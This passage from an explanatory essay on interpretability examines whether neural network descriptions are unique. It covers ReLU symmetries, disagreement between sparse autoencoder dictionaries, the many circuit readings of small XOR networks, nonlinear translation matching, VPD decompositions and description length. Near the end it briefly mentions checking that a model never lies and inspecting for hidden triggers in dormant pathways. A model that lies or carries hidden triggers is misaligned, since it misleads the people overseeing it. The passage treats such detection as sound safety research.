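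This holds only if the network is minimal. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, the network computes the same function whether their output weights are 1 and 2, 4 and −1, or any other pair that adds up to 3.

ReLU networks are less tidy. Here are two with three neurons each:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)  
ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

For the input (1, 2), the upper network gives 1 + 2 + 0 and the lower one gives 0 + 0 + 3. Their outputs are equal on every input because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the difference is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0. But no reordering or rescaling of the neurons turns one network into the other.

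Deeper networks can have further freedoms. The output h of a ReLU is never negative, so a later neuron that computes ReLU(−h − 1) always outputs zero, and its output weight can have any value. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before includes some networks with no freedoms except reordering and rescaling. Grigsby and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. In their experiments on untrained networks, extra freedoms became more common with depth and less common with width.

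All these results assume that two networks give exactly the same output on every possible input. Networks that match only on a limited set of inputs can differ much more internally. The modular addition networks, for example, learned the same task with different wave frequencies.

### A canonical file is still unreadable

If a network has only the harmless freedoms, sorting and rescaling its neurons produces a canonical file. But the file has as many neurons as before, and they respond to the same mixtures of unrelated things, so having a standard way to write down the weights doesn't help anyone understand them.

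To understand the weights, researchers divide them into parts, and they have to choose how. The small matrix, for example, could be split into two coordinates or into an average and a difference.

A fixed rule can remove these choices too. Gentile and colleagues used singular value decomposition on CLIP, partly because SAEs trained on similar data can produce very different dictionaries. Anyone who applies the decomposition to the same attention head gets the same directions, apart from their signs, as long as no two directions have equal strength. (Both splits of the small matrix are valid singular value decompositions, because all the strengths there are equal.)

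However, this rule can't find more directions than the size of the matrix allows. It would find only two directions in the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions. A description can be canonical, in that everyone who follows the same procedure gets the same result, and still miss the features.

### A larger network behind the smaller one

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes a more ambitious candidate for the unpacked form. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily imitates a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. Recovering this larger network would unpack the smaller one. Like the program an analyst writes to replace a packer's private interpreter, the larger network would be equivalent to the original but would never have existed in the computer's memory.

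In the pentagon experiment, the larger network has five neurons because the researchers made five features. For a real model, nobody knows how big the larger network should be. The width of the residual stream doesn't determine how many features there are, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. One definition of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. But an even larger network might devote separate neurons to narrower properties.

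*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. Both can describe every coloured shape perfectly, and the activations don't show which dictionary is the real one. The usual training penalty favours the nine combinations, just as it favoured the diagonal direction in the earlier example.

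### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). They tested whether SAEs find such a set, mainly on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

To test completeness, they added individual features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's error fell, the new feature had supplied missing information, and if it rose, the feature had duplicated information already there. Some features lowered the error and others raised it. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768. One of these 657 responded to "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than when it wasn't, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

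Using a bigger dictionary doesn't settle the question, because the error kept falling with every doubling from 768 to 49,152 features, by between 9% and 18% each time.

The features in the larger dictionaries were also less atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature SAE to see whether they were combinations of simpler directions. The second SAE described each feature with about four parts on average. The parts of an "Albert Einstein" feature included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of small SAEs.

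This division into parts explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the "Einstein" feature may contain something its parts don't. Even a perfect division wouldn't prove that the parts are the model's real units, since a model could have one mechanism for scientists in general and another for Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers either to look for them with other methods or to choose the dictionary size that works best for the task.

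### Dictionaries from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs of the same size on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to be as similar as possible, once by input direction and once by output direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Each had about 33,000. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

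Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a one-sentence description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might never have found the country-name feature.

Some of this disagreement comes from the training method. Larger dictionaries agreed less, longer training increased agreement, and an older type of SAE agreed more than the newer type used for the main results. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of the older type found over 90% of features shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose explain that SAE training has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Two runs could therefore disagree even if a single best dictionary existed, because both had missed it.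 Agreement wouldn't prove that the runs had found the model's own features, since two runs of one method have the same biases.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, across several models, layers and types of SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features each had little effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

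But the unstable features still captured some of the model's structure. Suppose a model uses a plane in its activation space, with activations spread evenly in every direction across it. Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe these activations no better than features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Different runs may then produce different pairs, although both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues showed in an artificial model, where they knew the true features, that SAEs can recover the right subspace without recovering the individual features in it. Part of a readable description might therefore be canonical at the level of groups of directions, even if the directions within a group are arbitrary.

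### Thousands of accounts of one small network

The problem might be specific to SAEs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, without using SAEs. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their paper shares the title *Everything Everywhere All at Once* with the one on task vectors.

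They looked for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they tried every set of neurons and connections and kept the sets that compute XOR on their own. Then they looked for logic gates that matched each neuron. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total.
- Starting from an algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that behave like those gates. To check a match, they swapped values between runs and compared the effects on the network and the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

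One neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose its activation is half the sum of its two inputs. To read it as a logic gate, a researcher must choose a cut-off above which the activation counts as 1.

| Inputs | Activation | Read with a cut-off of 0.25 | Read with a cut-off of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut-off the neuron computes "or", and with the higher one it computes "and". Both readings fit every activation, and the number of possible readings multiplies from layer to layer. But one could also say that this neuron counts its inputs and that both readings simplify this. Some of the 45,500 readings may therefore conflict less than one would expect from their number.

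The test for circuits was also fairly weak, because it removed everything outside the circuit at once. The VPD experiments showed that a small set of parts can pass this test but fail when some of the other parts are restored. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, which would probably exclude many of the 85 circuits.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a small network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks than these networks do, so it may have less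 room for alternative explanations, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check.

### Any algorithm fits if the translation is free

To match a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear rules. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the rule can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

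One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated translation can then recover the input from the activations and calculate whatever the algorithm would. The network matches the algorithm perfectly, but only because the translation performs the computation.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on a standard test in which a language model must identify who received something. For example, it should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their translations matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy in models that can't do the task at all because their weights are still random.

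Allowing only linear translations prevents such empty matches, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. In one of the experiments, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models trained. This suggests that a match is better evidence when the translation is simple, but applying this idea requires a way to measure simplicity.

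### The same number of pieces, but different pieces

VPD avoids one of the problems with dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on the same language model with four capacities, from about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. The number active at least once in every million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The figure of nearly 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different threshold.) Transcoders used nearly all their capacity, whether they had about 4,000 features or 32,000.

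VPD's strict removal test explains the difference. If VPD split a mechanism into copies for different texts, the test could switch the unneeded copies back on and spoil the output, so splitting has no advantage in VPD.

This is better evidence of a natural size than any of the SAE experiments provide. It comes from one language model, though Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in toy models and a smaller model trained on stories. A stable number of pieces also doesn't show that the pieces are the same. For example, both splits of the small matrix have two parts, but the parts in one split are different from those in the other.

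Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD from different random starts. For each direction in one run, they found the most similar direction in another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
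| Transcoders with their usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders with their usual training | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final predictions | 0.35 |

The similarity of two whole subcomponents is the similarity of their input directions multiplied by that of their output directions, so if both are 0.5, the result is only 0.25. The VPD runs agreed with each other far more than chance would produce, but much less than transcoders with their usual training did. Transcoders trained on final predictions, as VPD is, agreed slightly less than VPD. In these experiments, transcoders with their usual training found similar pieces each time, but the number of pieces depended on the size the researcher chose. VPD produced a consistent number of pieces, but the pieces themselves varied more between runs.

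The low agreement between VPD runs also weakens another of Bushnaq and colleagues' results. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% for the features of a small transcoder and a large one. They treat multiple matches as a sign of splitting. But if VPD runs differ this much, many subcomponents probably had no close match, so few could have had more than one.

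They think a network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to it, so they don't conclude that VPD has failed. Training likewise has many good solutions, which is partly why it finds them. They would welcome more agreement between runs but consider faithfulness more important.

### Choosing the shortest description

When several descriptions fit, choosing the shortest doesn't always produce one answer, as the colours and shapes show. Suppose the nine combinations are equally common and storing one feature takes 1,000 bits. The full description is the dictionary plus a list of the active features for each input.

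| Dictionary and code | Bits to store the dictionary | Bits for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Six features, each named by a number from 1 to 6 | 6,000 | 2 × log₂6 = 5.17 |
| Nine features, each named by a number from 1 to 9 | 9,000 | log₂9 = 3.17 |
| Six features, with the colour always named before the shape | 6,000 | 2 × log₂3 = 3.17 |

If the features in both dictionaries are simply numbered, the nine-feature dictionary gives the shorter description when there are more than 1,500 inputs. But if the code always lists a colour and then a shape, the six-feature dictionary always gives the shorter description. So for the same inputs, which dictionary is better can depend on the language used to describe them.

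The general theory has the same limitation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This amount hardly matters for very large objects, but it can easily exceed the difference between two competing explanations of a network. In general, no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, for reasons related to the halting problem.

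Bushnaq and colleagues face a practical version of this choice when they group subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Their grouping method looks for the shortest description, and a setting called α determines how much it charges for complicated groups. In a simplified case that they work out, joining two subcomponents shortens the description if

α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂k / 2)

where p is how often the model needs one subcomponent when it needs the other, and k is the total number of groups. If k is 10,000, an α of 10 joins pairs with p above about 60%, and an α of 5 joins pairs with p above about 43%. Two subcomponents that the model uses together half the time therefore form one mechanism at α = 5 and two mechanisms at α = 10. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully, and they seldom needed the groups in their analysis.

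Researchers also have to decide what to describe. SAE training shortens the description of activations and VPD shortens the description of weights, but the aim is to understand the computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left several explanations, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

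### Uses that don't need a unique description

Some researchers respond that a description only has to be useful. Physicists can describe a moving object with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and consider it reasonable to judge explanations by whether they help people predict or control a model. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

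This reply is fairly strong for neural networks because disagreements between descriptions are easy to test. If two descriptions predict different outputs for some input or some change to the network, a researcher can run the network and see which is right. Either one will do for prediction and control if their predictions never differ.

Even the more ambitious uses may not require uniqueness. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that listing all of a model's features would let someone check that it will never lie. The list must be complete, but any complete list would work, so the missing features that Leask and colleagues found are a more serious obstacle than the lack of a single correct dictionary.

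Uniqueness matters more when people compare descriptions. Suppose a developer trains a new SAE after every update to a model and finds that a third of the features have changed. Given the agreement Paulo and Belrose measured, this could happen even if the model hadn't changed. The developer would have to keep the old SAE and check how well it still fits, or compare only the features that reappear reliably.

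People may also disagree about which purpose matters. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that finds where a network stores a variable by changing its activations. Critics argued that these changes can activate dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. Defenders replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but an inspector looking for hidden triggers also needs to know which pathways are dormant and what would activate them.
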